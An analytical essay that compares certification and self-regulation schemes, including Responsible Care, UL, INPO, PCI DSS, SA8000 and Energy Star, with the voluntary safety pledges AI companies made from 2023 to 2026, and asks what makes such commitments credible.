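The contrast with Responsible Care may be the best reason for caution about ISO 14001. The chemical industry modelled its certificate on ISO 14001, and members could use a combined audit to meet both. Yet when the association required all its members to be certified, researchers detected no improvement. Most ISO 14001 plants had chosen to be certified, and some of their better performance may come from the kind of management that chooses certification. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this, but a statistical correction is less convincing than random assignment.

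### Privacy seals: who buys the certificate

Self-selection makes it harder for researchers to measure a programme's effect on its members. But which firms choose to join may be the most important thing for a customer to know about a certificate, because firms with worse records may be more likely to join (adverse selection).

TRUSTe, an American company, sold websites a seal vouching for their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked sites that displayed the seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded websites' software to look for harmful programs and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe's sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites it tested overall. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex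 commercial sites, so it was not simply because such sites were more likely both to misbehave and to want a seal.

TRUSTe earned its income from the sites it certified and rarely withdrew a seal. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better, and its sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual re-checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

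Edelman's comparison does not show that the seal made any website worse. SiteAdvisor also tested for spam and harmful downloads, whereas TRUSTe mainly reviewed what sites said about privacy. But few visitors would have known this, and those who took the seal as a sign of safety were choosing from a riskier group of sites.

### Hospitals: private certifiers against state inspectors

In American health care, "accreditation" means what ISO/IEC would call certification. A hospital that wants to treat patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, can either pay a private body to accredit it or have state inspectors review it.

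*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that used state inspection. The data covered more than four million Medicare patients with common conditions.

| Outcome | Accredited | State inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
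| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of 5 stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the researchers' standard, and they were in opposite directions. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission, by far the largest accreditor, did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

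In the study, patients did about equally well whether a private accrediting body or the state inspected their hospital. All the hospitals had some form of inspection, so the result does not show that inspection is useless. The researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals and their patients, but the accredited hospitals had chosen their inspector, and hospitals under state inspection tend to be smaller and more rural.

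### Restaurant grades: disclosure without a choice

Self-selection is not a problem when a government makes every business publish a grade. In 1998 Los Angeles County inspectors began giving restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B or C on a card to display in the window. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. For years this was a standard example of how publishing information can make businesses safer.

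Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) then re-examined the reported fall in illness in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using better hospital data and additional records of illnesses that doctors must report. They did not confirm that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The researchers found the same "effect" in other Southern California counties, although none of them had changed its restaurant grading.

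Making the scheme compulsory solved one problem but created another, because it became hard to separate the effect of the grades from that of everything else that happened in Los Angeles at about that time. The higher scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because although restaurants may have become cleaner, inspectors may also have become more reluctant to deny a restaurant an A once the grade was to be displayed in its window.

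### What the studies support about checks and penalties

| Programme | Outside check | Sanction | Effect found | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | None required | Expulsion, never used | Pollution no better or worse; fewer accidents | Accident estimates vary widely with the method |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Audit of management systems | Loss of certificate or membership | No detectable change in pollution or accidents | Companies may have improved before 2005 |
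| 33/50 | None of participants' promises; plants had to report releases by law | None | Disputed | Results depend on the comparison group and on allowing for trends |
| ISO 14001 | Usually an audit of management systems | Loss of certificate | Lower emissions in some studies, little or no change in others | Better-managed plants may choose to join |
| TRUSTe | Light review, missed re-checks | Withdrawal, rarely used | Certified sites were riskier | Tests covered spam and downloads more than privacy |
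| Hospital accreditation | Inspection by a private body | Loss of accreditation | About the same as state inspection | No comparison with uninspected hospitals |
| Restaurant grades | Inspection by the county | Low grade on display | Higher scores; fall in illness now in doubt | Salmonella outbreak just before grading began |

Programmes without outside checks or real penalties have a poor record. Darnall and Sides pooled studies covering more than 30,000 companies and found that those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7 per cent better than participants, according to a 2008 article in the trade magazine *Environmental Protection*. A review of voluntary programmes in *Resources* (2007) found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements, and its authors would not recommend them where the aim is a major change in behaviour.

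An outside check may not be enough. Responsible Care is the clearest case of a programme that added one while keeping much the same members, and the change had no measurable effect. The ISO 14001 results are more encouraging but inconsistent. Together, these results suggest that auditing a company's procedures sometimes helps but is unlikely to change much on its own.

The evidence on sanctions is even thinner, because none of these studies compares a programme with strong penalties to an otherwise similar one with weak penalties. King and Lenox infer from the failure of Responsible Care that such programmes may need well-informed outsiders who can punish members. They contrast it with INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, which was backed by a government regulator. INPO twice showed the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator shut a plant down. King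 argues more broadly in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. This fits the result from Gujarat, where honest audits changed the behaviour of plants that had reason to fear the regulator. But INPO's success is a single case, and its few members hardly competed with each other.

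### From toxic releases to AI

King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the law required thousands of plants, whether or not they belonged to the programme, to report the same chemicals every year. They note that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Frontier AI is one of them, because it has only a handful of developers and no comparable yearly figures from before they made their pledges.

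Rare disasters are the hardest outcome to study statistically. Suppose again that ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident every year. The industry can then expect one accident every five years, or one every ten years if a certificate halved the risk. After a decade, researchers would have to distinguish an expected two accidents from an expected one.

More frequent harms, such as leaked data or deleted files, would be easier to study if every developer had to report them in the same way. Voluntary reports would be a poor substitute, because companies may report strategically. Vidovic and Khanna cite research that found this bias in companies' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas reductions to the American government. Even compulsory figures can mislead, because a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them. King and Lenox acknowledge that Responsible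 Care members may have seemed dirtier partly because they measured their emissions more carefully. Similarly, an AI developer with good monitoring could report more incidents than a careless competitor.

The findings about who joins probably apply to AI better than the effect sizes do, because those findings depend on companies' incentives rather than the type of harm. An AI certificate that is easy to get and hard to lose could attract the developers that most need to look safe, as TRUSTe's seal attracted the websites that most needed to look trustworthy. If developers respond to pledges as chemical companies did, they will make more progress on dangers that cost them money directly, such as the theft of their models, than on misuse that mainly harms other people.

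## Case histories: certification schemes that took hold and schemes that failed

Statistical studies measure a scheme's average effect on its members but seldom show why companies took one certificate seriously and treated another as paperwork. Case histories show this better because they record who put pressure on whom. Four questions apply to every scheme: who demanded the certificate, who paid for it, who checked the certifier, and what happened to companies that failed to meet the requirements.

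### Underwriters Laboratories and the fire insurers

In 1893 fire insurers were nervous about the electric lighting at the Chicago world's fair. William Henry Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, came to examine the wiring and then persuaded insurers to pay for a permanent testing laboratory. It opened in 1894 and took the name Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1901.

The insurers wanted honest test results because they had to pay when a faulty switch burned down a building. They could charge more to insure premises with unapproved equipment, or refuse to cover them, so a manufacturer that failed the test risked losing even customers who had never heard of UL. Fires were also common enough for insurers to notice from their claims if UL was passing dangerous products.

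Manufacturers' fees replaced the insurers' subsidy during the 1910s, so the companies UL audits have paid for its work for over a century. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that products still match the sample that passed, and UL can withdraw its mark. Many American cities and states later added pressure when they wrote approval by a recognised laboratory into their electrical codes. Since 1988 the federal workplace safety regulator has run a programme that recognises and audits such laboratories, including UL.

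### The nuclear operators' institute

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 partly melted a reactor core and put the future of every American nuclear utility in doubt. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO worked and considered whether oil companies should copy it.

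INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying data from the site, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two writing up and reviewing the results. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection.

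INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At the dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1.

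The public never sees these grades, so INPO does not certify plants in ISO/IEC's sense. The grades matter because of the few who do see them, including Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that covers damage at the plants and charges lower premiums to sites with top grades. Because NEIL belongs to its customers, each utility helps pay for its competitors' accidents. NEIL also requires utilities to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. INPO wrote in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) that it had never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance.

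The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO doesn't routinely share its grades with the NRC but does notify it of serious problems at particular plants. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for example, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and sent more inspectors and sterner letters. The plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. An industry panel that INPO had convened then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. According to the oil spill commission, nobody in the industry doubted INPO's power after that, although more than two years of pressure from other utilities had not closed the plant.

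The industry's record has improved since then. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent and most had no such shutdowns. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a chapter by INPO, puts the median above 93 per cent at the end of 2024. It is hard to say how much of this is INPO's doing. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belonged, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was also tightening its rules after the accident.

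Member utilities fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) through dues, and their chief executives sit on its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can therefore be impartial. The usual danger of companies paying their own auditor is weaker here, though, because a utility cannot switch to a more lenient one.

New companies are now testing how much the arrangement depends on a small group that remembers Three Mile Island. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. One start-up thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet decided how to oversee very small reactors. The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because its chair considers the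 industry's own safety culture strong and INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Insurers consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor, which may persuade the new companies to join.

The oil spill commission thought an INPO for oil was worth trying but saw obstacles. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while oil companies drill in changing conditions with technology they want to keep from competitors. Frontier AI developers also want to keep their technology from competitors, and an engineer on loan from one company would learn a great deal of commercially valuable information by inspecting another.

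### Certificates written into contracts

SOC 2 is a type of report on how well a company protects the data it handles for other companies. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced it around 2011. An accounting firm examines the company's safeguards, either on a single date (Type 1) or over several months (Type 2), and gives an opinion on them.

No general law requires a SOC 2 report. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) attributes the spread of SOC 2 to business customers, who began to demand independent evidence of security when choosing suppliers. A software company that wanted to sell to a bank then needed a report, and often asked its own suppliers for one. This explanation is plausible, but the paper provides no measurements to support it.

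In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier chooses and pays the accounting firm, whose work other accountants review every few years under the profession's peer review programme. The accountant lists the safeguards that did not work and can qualify the overall opinion, but no supplier formally fails, and the customer decides whether the findings matter. The supplier also designs its own safeguards and decides whether the report will cover anything beyond security, such as privacy. A customer who asks only whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report may therefore learn very little.

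In December 2004 Visa, Mastercard and three other payment card companies agreed on a common security standard, PCI DSS, for everyone who handles card data. The card networks' contracts bind the banks, which in turn require merchants to comply. The largest merchants, those with more than six million transactions a year on one network, need an annual on-site assessment, while most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire. Merchants pay for their own assessments. A council that the card companies founded in 2006 approves the assessors and can remove them from its list. A merchant that does not comply can face fines, passed down through its bank, and could ultimately lose the right to take cards.

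Backed by that threat, the standard spread widely, but it did not reliably protect card data. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed its assessment in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed that criminals had broken into its network, and the theft was later estimated at about 130 million card numbers. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and within three months thieves had taken 40 million card numbers from its tills.

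Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and put it back within weeks. A Visa executive argued at the time that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. That may have been true, since security can lapse the day after an assessor leaves. But if every breach proves that the company had stopped complying, no breach can count against the standard, and customers still can't tell from a certificate whether a company complies today.

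### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, fire destroyed the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. An early inquiry counted 259 deaths, while later reports put the toll at 262. The factory had no fire alarms, two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and grids covered the windows. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, it had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety.

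Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case* traces how this happened. The group campaigns for garment workers and was a party to the dispute. Social Accountability International (SAI), an American non-profit, owns the standard, and a sister body accredits the certifiers, including the Italian company RINA. RINA never visited the factory and subcontracted the work to RI&CA, a Pakistani firm that had no accreditation and passed an unusually high share of the factories it audited. The accreditation body had therefore checked RINA but not the firm that did the inspection. Survivors also said that managers had threatened to dismiss workers who told auditors the truth about conditions.

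The factory's main customer, the German discount retailer KiK, said that an independent firm had also audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". KiK's statement appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*. Given what investigators found in the ruins, the factory had probably learned to hide its problems rather than solved them.

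RINA defended its report and blamed the government for failing to follow up its inspections. SAI said RINA alone was responsible for the decision, and later banned subcontracting in Pakistan. KiK paid $1 million in emergency relief and in 2016 agreed to pay a further $5.15 million. In 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Arson would explain how the fire started, but not why so many people could not get out, a danger that a safety audit should have identified.

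Families and campaigners also complained about RINA under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which are not legally binding. They signed a mediated settlement in 2019, but RINA refused to. The following year Italy's office for the guidelines, which could not compel companies to act, recommended that RINA make "a humanitarian gesture" to the families, according to the OECD's *Ali Enterprises Factory Fire Affectees Association (AEFFAA) and other associations & RINA*.

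### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013, seven months after the Karachi fire, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Private auditors had visited at least two of the factories inside, but their checks did not cover the building's strength.

Within weeks, clothing brands and two international trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It differed from SA8000 in several ways. The brands, eventually more than 200, paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. The Accord hired the engineers itself, so a factory could not choose its inspector, and it published the results. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford repairs, and to stop buying from any that refused to make them.

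The unions could also enforce the agreement against the brands, whereas the families had nobody they could hold to SA8000's promises. In 2016 the unions took two companies to arbitration in The Hague for failing to get factories repaired on time. Both cases ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

By 2018 the Accord had inspected about 1,600 factories and reported that roughly 85 per cent of the hazards found in first inspections had been fixed, though many repairs finished years late. It had advantages that other schemes cannot count on, including worldwide attention after one of the worst industrial disasters in history and hazards that an engineer can see, such as a locked door or an overloaded column. Its members still judged it worth extending, and in December 2022 they announced a similar agreement for Pakistan.

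### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. In the years before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and sold them to investors, who relied on agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) to say which were safe. Regulators relied on ratings too, requiring many banks and funds to hold only highly rated securities or to set aside more capital against the others.

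The bank that assembled a security paid for its credit rating and could go to another agency if it disliked the likely result. Bolton and colleagues modelled this practice, known as ratings shopping. Before Congress passed a law in 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised credit rating agencies but had little power to supervise them.

Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission called the credit rating agencies key enablers of the crisis and blamed both flawed models and the pressure to win business. The agencies had treated a steep nationwide fall in house prices as very unlikely, so they underestimated the risk that thousands of securities would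 fail together.

S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required annual inspections of the rating agencies and required federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had also voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security, much as the experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it, so issuers still choose and pay their raters.

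### PIP breast implants

European law required companies to obtain a certificate before selling breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, which approved its quality system in 1997. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit in advance. PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents, and hid the evidence before the auditors came.

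Surgeons noticed that too many PIP breast implants were rupturing. In March 2010, inspectors from the French regulator visited the factory, found unapproved silicone and stopped sales. By then, an estimated 400,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

The courts spent much longer on whether the certifier was also to blame. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's purchase records, though they did have to act on evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that PIP deceived it, but a Paris appeal court found the certifier negligent in 2021. PIP's purchase records would have shown that it had bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

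A European regulation passed in 2017 requires certifiers to make at least one unannounced visit every five years and to test samples. National authorities, who had supervised certifiers unevenly, must now assess them jointly with experts from the European Commission and other countries.

### Energy Star before and after 2011

Products with Energy Star, the American efficiency label, were in high demand. Federal agencies had to buy labelled products or ones that met a similar government standard, and buyers could get tax credits and a share of nearly $300 million in rebates. But manufacturers mostly tested their own products, and the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, which ran the scheme together, did not verify the results.

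The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested Energy Star's controls by inventing four companies and submitting 20 products that did not exist. According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), the scheme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. The approved products included a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, and an "air cleaner" whose picture showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. The scheme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. Real companies then contacted two of the invented firms to place orders.

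Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from a third party, and this requirement didn't help unless officials checked that the confirmation existed. Both rejections came from these four, after officials contacted the outside body or found no sign of its approval. For the air cleaner, they accepted an email from the invented company saying that the product met the outside laboratory's standard.

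Officials replied that they tested some products after sale and that manufacturers reported each other. Rivals' complaints about LG's refrigerators had indeed led the Department of Energy to order the label off some of them. GAO did not test either of these checks. EPA's own inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification worked, and the two agencies had planned a reform before GAO's findings made headlines.

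Since 1 January 2011, a manufacturer has needed a certificate from an independent body before it can use the Energy Star label. A2LA, one of the organisations that accredit these certifiers and the laboratories, notes that a manufacturer may still use its own laboratory if a certifier supervises it. Certifiers must also retest some products already on sale. EPA can nominate up to half of the products to be retested, and certifiers pick the rest at random. EPA listed 1,218 models for testing in 2023 and disqualified 74 that year (EPA, 2024). These figures don't give a failure rate for the whole market, because the sample includes models that EPA singled out and some of the 74 may have failed in an earlier year.

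In interviews for GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), some manufacturers complained about the cost of certification under the reform and said they might take part less. Many also said they could not sell in some markets without the label, which probably explains why the scheme could become stricter without losing most of its participants.

### What the cases have in common

| Scheme | Who demanded it | Who paid | Who checked the certifier | What happened to those who failed |
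|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Fire insurers, later building codes | Insurers, then manufacturers | Insurers, later a federal regulator | Hard to sell or insure |
| INPO | The utilities, their insurer | Utilities, through dues | Its members; the NRC observes some work | Pressure from peers, higher premiums, NRC action |
| SOC 2 | Business customers | The supplier | Other accountants | Customers decide |
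| PCI DSS | Card networks | The merchant | The card companies' council | Fines, possible loss of card payments |
| SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Clothing buyers | The factory | An accreditation body that had not checked the subcontractor | The factory passed |
| Bangladesh Accord | Unions and brands | Brands | Unions and brands jointly, with published results | Repairs or loss of orders |
| Credit ratings to 2008 | Investors, financial rules | The issuing bank | SEC, with little power before 2006 | The bank could try another agency |
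| PIP implants | European law | The manufacturer | National authorities, unevenly | PIP passed until the French regulator came |
| Energy Star to 2010 | Federal buyers, rebates, consumers | Manufacturers tested their own products | For most products there was no certifier | Few checks, mostly after sale |
| Energy Star from 2011 | The same | The manufacturer | Accreditation bodies and EPA | Loss of the label |

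Every scheme on this list that took hold had an insurer, a regulator or large customers behind it. The best candidate for an exception is kosher food certification in the United States, which is not on the list. It grew largely through demand from observant Jewish consumers, who care a great deal about the result and tell each other about lapses. Few users of AI models are in a position to do the same for safety testing.

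The failed schemes also had powerful backing. Federal agencies had to buy efficient products, financial rules favoured highly rated securities, and European law kept uncertified implants off the market. A powerful buyer or regulator can make companies want a certificate, but this does not ensure that the certificate is accurate, and it increases the reward for a false one. The source of funding does not distinguish the failures from the successes either, since the company being examined also paid in most of the successful schemes.

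A better way to distinguish the schemes that took hold from those that failed is whether the party demanding the certificate would lose by a false one and would find out in time. Fire insurers paid for UL's mistakes and saw them in their claims. The utilities insured each other, so they shared each other's losses. A government office with an inefficient refrigerator would hardly notice it on the electricity bill, and KiK got its clothes at the agreed price whether or not the factory's exits were open. Investors in mortgage securities fit this pattern less neatly. They had every reason to care and lost enormous sums, but the losses arrived all at once, after years in which the ratings had seemed accurate. A certificate against rare AI disasters could also seem accurate for years.

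The stronger schemes also inspected products or buildings directly. UL's inspectors compare products with the approved sample, the Accord's engineers examined factory columns, and Energy Star's certifiers now retest appliances. PIP's auditors, by contrast, read documents that the company had prepared for them.

The oil spill commission describes two more cases in which a voluntary scheme replaced a regulator, rather than supplementing one, and did badly. In 2004 the SEC let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, which its chairman closed in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed". American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the EPA held back from regulating it. In 2008 a coal ash dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons.

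All these cases are famous, which limits what anyone can infer from them. A scheme that inspected carelessly for thirty years but was lucky enough to avoid a public failure would not appear in the table. The cases show how a certificate can gain or lose influence, but not how often either happens, and the conditions that seem decisive are easier to pick out once the outcome is known. SOC 2 and PCI DSS took hold in the sense that they spread, but their spread is not evidence that they prevented many thefts.

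## What AI companies pledged from 2023 to 2026 and what they did

In July 2023, seven developers made the first large joint pledge on AI safety at the White House's request. The pledge carried no penalty for a company that broke it. Nobody outside the companies had a stake in it comparable to that of fire insurers, who paid for the damage when Underwriters Laboratories passed a faulty switch.

### The White House pledges of 2023

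Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies followed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, contains eight promises:

1. Test new models through internal and external red-teaming, for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.
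2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it.)
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits and the safety tests.
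7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these pledges are easy to check, such as paying outsiders who find flaws. But the pledge to test models doesn't specify any result that would require a company to delay a release or change the model. A developer could find every danger on the list and still release the model unchanged without breaking its pledge.

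The pledges also cover only some models. In July, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any yet released. The September version applied them to models more powerful than the company's own best, which brought in companies behind the frontier whose models might never have counted under the July wording. It still leaves out a cheaper model that is slightly weaker overall than the company's best, even if the cheaper model is better at writing attack software.

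The companies said they intended to keep their pledges until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a few months after the first pledges, was later revoked, but the pledges have never been formally withdrawn.

### Scoring the companies on what they published

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if they found one of its own documents showing it had done what the indicator described.

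The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. On six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got any points.

Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Its six members (the July signatories except Inflection) took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each, so the other ten companies must have averaged less than 48 per cent. Members aren't necessarily more careful. Membership probably earned points by itself, because one indicator was whether a company belonged to a forum for sharing information. Most members are also very large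 companies, with more staff to write the documents the researchers looked for.

The scores measure what companies disclose, and their conduct may be better or worse. A company scores a point for publishing a description of how it protects its weights, even if the protection is poor, and scores zero if it has excellent protection but keeps the details secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have sound security reasons for silence, and that only the sixth promise required them to publish anything. The 17 per cent for weight security is therefore probably the least reliable guide to what companies do. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

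Scores based on company disclosures can also make a company look better than it is. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be spent over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team by then. This promise was separate from the White House pledges but concerned the kind of safety research they cover. Wang and colleagues ignored press reports and leaks so that companies would control their own scores, which means reports like Fortune's could not have lowered OpenAI's score.

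The scores also don't show whether the pledges changed anything. Some companies were already red-teaming their models before July 2023, much as companies in the 33/50 programme got credit for pollution cuts they had made before it began. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after pledging, describing what they did for each promise. They also want pledges to specify what evidence would show that a company has kept its word, and to fit the company's line of business.

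### Seoul: promising to stop

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to assess their models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. Four more signed later. The companies also promised to take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", which lets each company decide when one is needed.

The Seoul commitments went further than the White House pledges because each company agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also agreed to publish its thresholds and plans in a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

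METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, counted 12 companies with such a policy by March 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI's inclusion shows that a published framework can mean little. In February 2025 xAI published a draft that applied only to future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the final framework in August, after releasing its next major model, Grok 4.

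Because each company writes its own thresholds, two companies can keep their promises while accepting quite different risks. One might treat a model as too dangerous if it gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while another might do so only if it gives an expert substantial help. The companies are in effect choosing their own standard, which is even easier than choosing a lenient certifier.

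Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether the company had kept its Seoul promises. It made the model publicly available on 25 March 2025 but published a short safety report only about three weeks later, and a fuller one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its promises. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It had earlier described the first release as experimental.

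Outsiders can check the dates in this dispute, but the dates alone don't show that Google broke a promise. The companies had promised in Seoul to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where this would reveal sensitive commercial information or increase risk. They had not promised to publish a safety report on the day of release. The complaint still seems fair as a criticism of Google's conduct, since a report that arrives three weeks late doesn't help anyone deciding whether to use the model in the meantime.

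The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is a broader scorecard, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their policies, research and practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. None got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can no longer control. The grades depend more on the graders' judgement than Wang and colleagues' points do. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, but it leaves the grading to the panel.

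### When a company rewrites its own pledge

A company that writes its own safety policy can also revise it. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, and to make it only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Anthropic made a bigger change. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' capabilities. Few AI companies had promised to give up as much. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the unconditional promise to pause and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic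 now says it would delay development in narrower circumstances, chiefly if it considers itself the leader in the AI race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's reason is that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. This fits Han and colleagues' model of an AI race, in which pledges worked because they were conditional. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise and got credit for it.

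Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft and told *Time* that the change was understandable but a sign that methods for assessing and controlling the risks are not keeping pace with the models. Painter also worried that, with no fixed threshold, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment that causes alarm.

In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. An auditor would find parts of this easier to check than the old policy, because a report's publication date is easy to verify, while "adequate safety measures" needed interpretation. But the old promise would have stopped a dangerous model if Anthropic kept it, while Anthropic might meet the new reporting schedule by only describing such a model.

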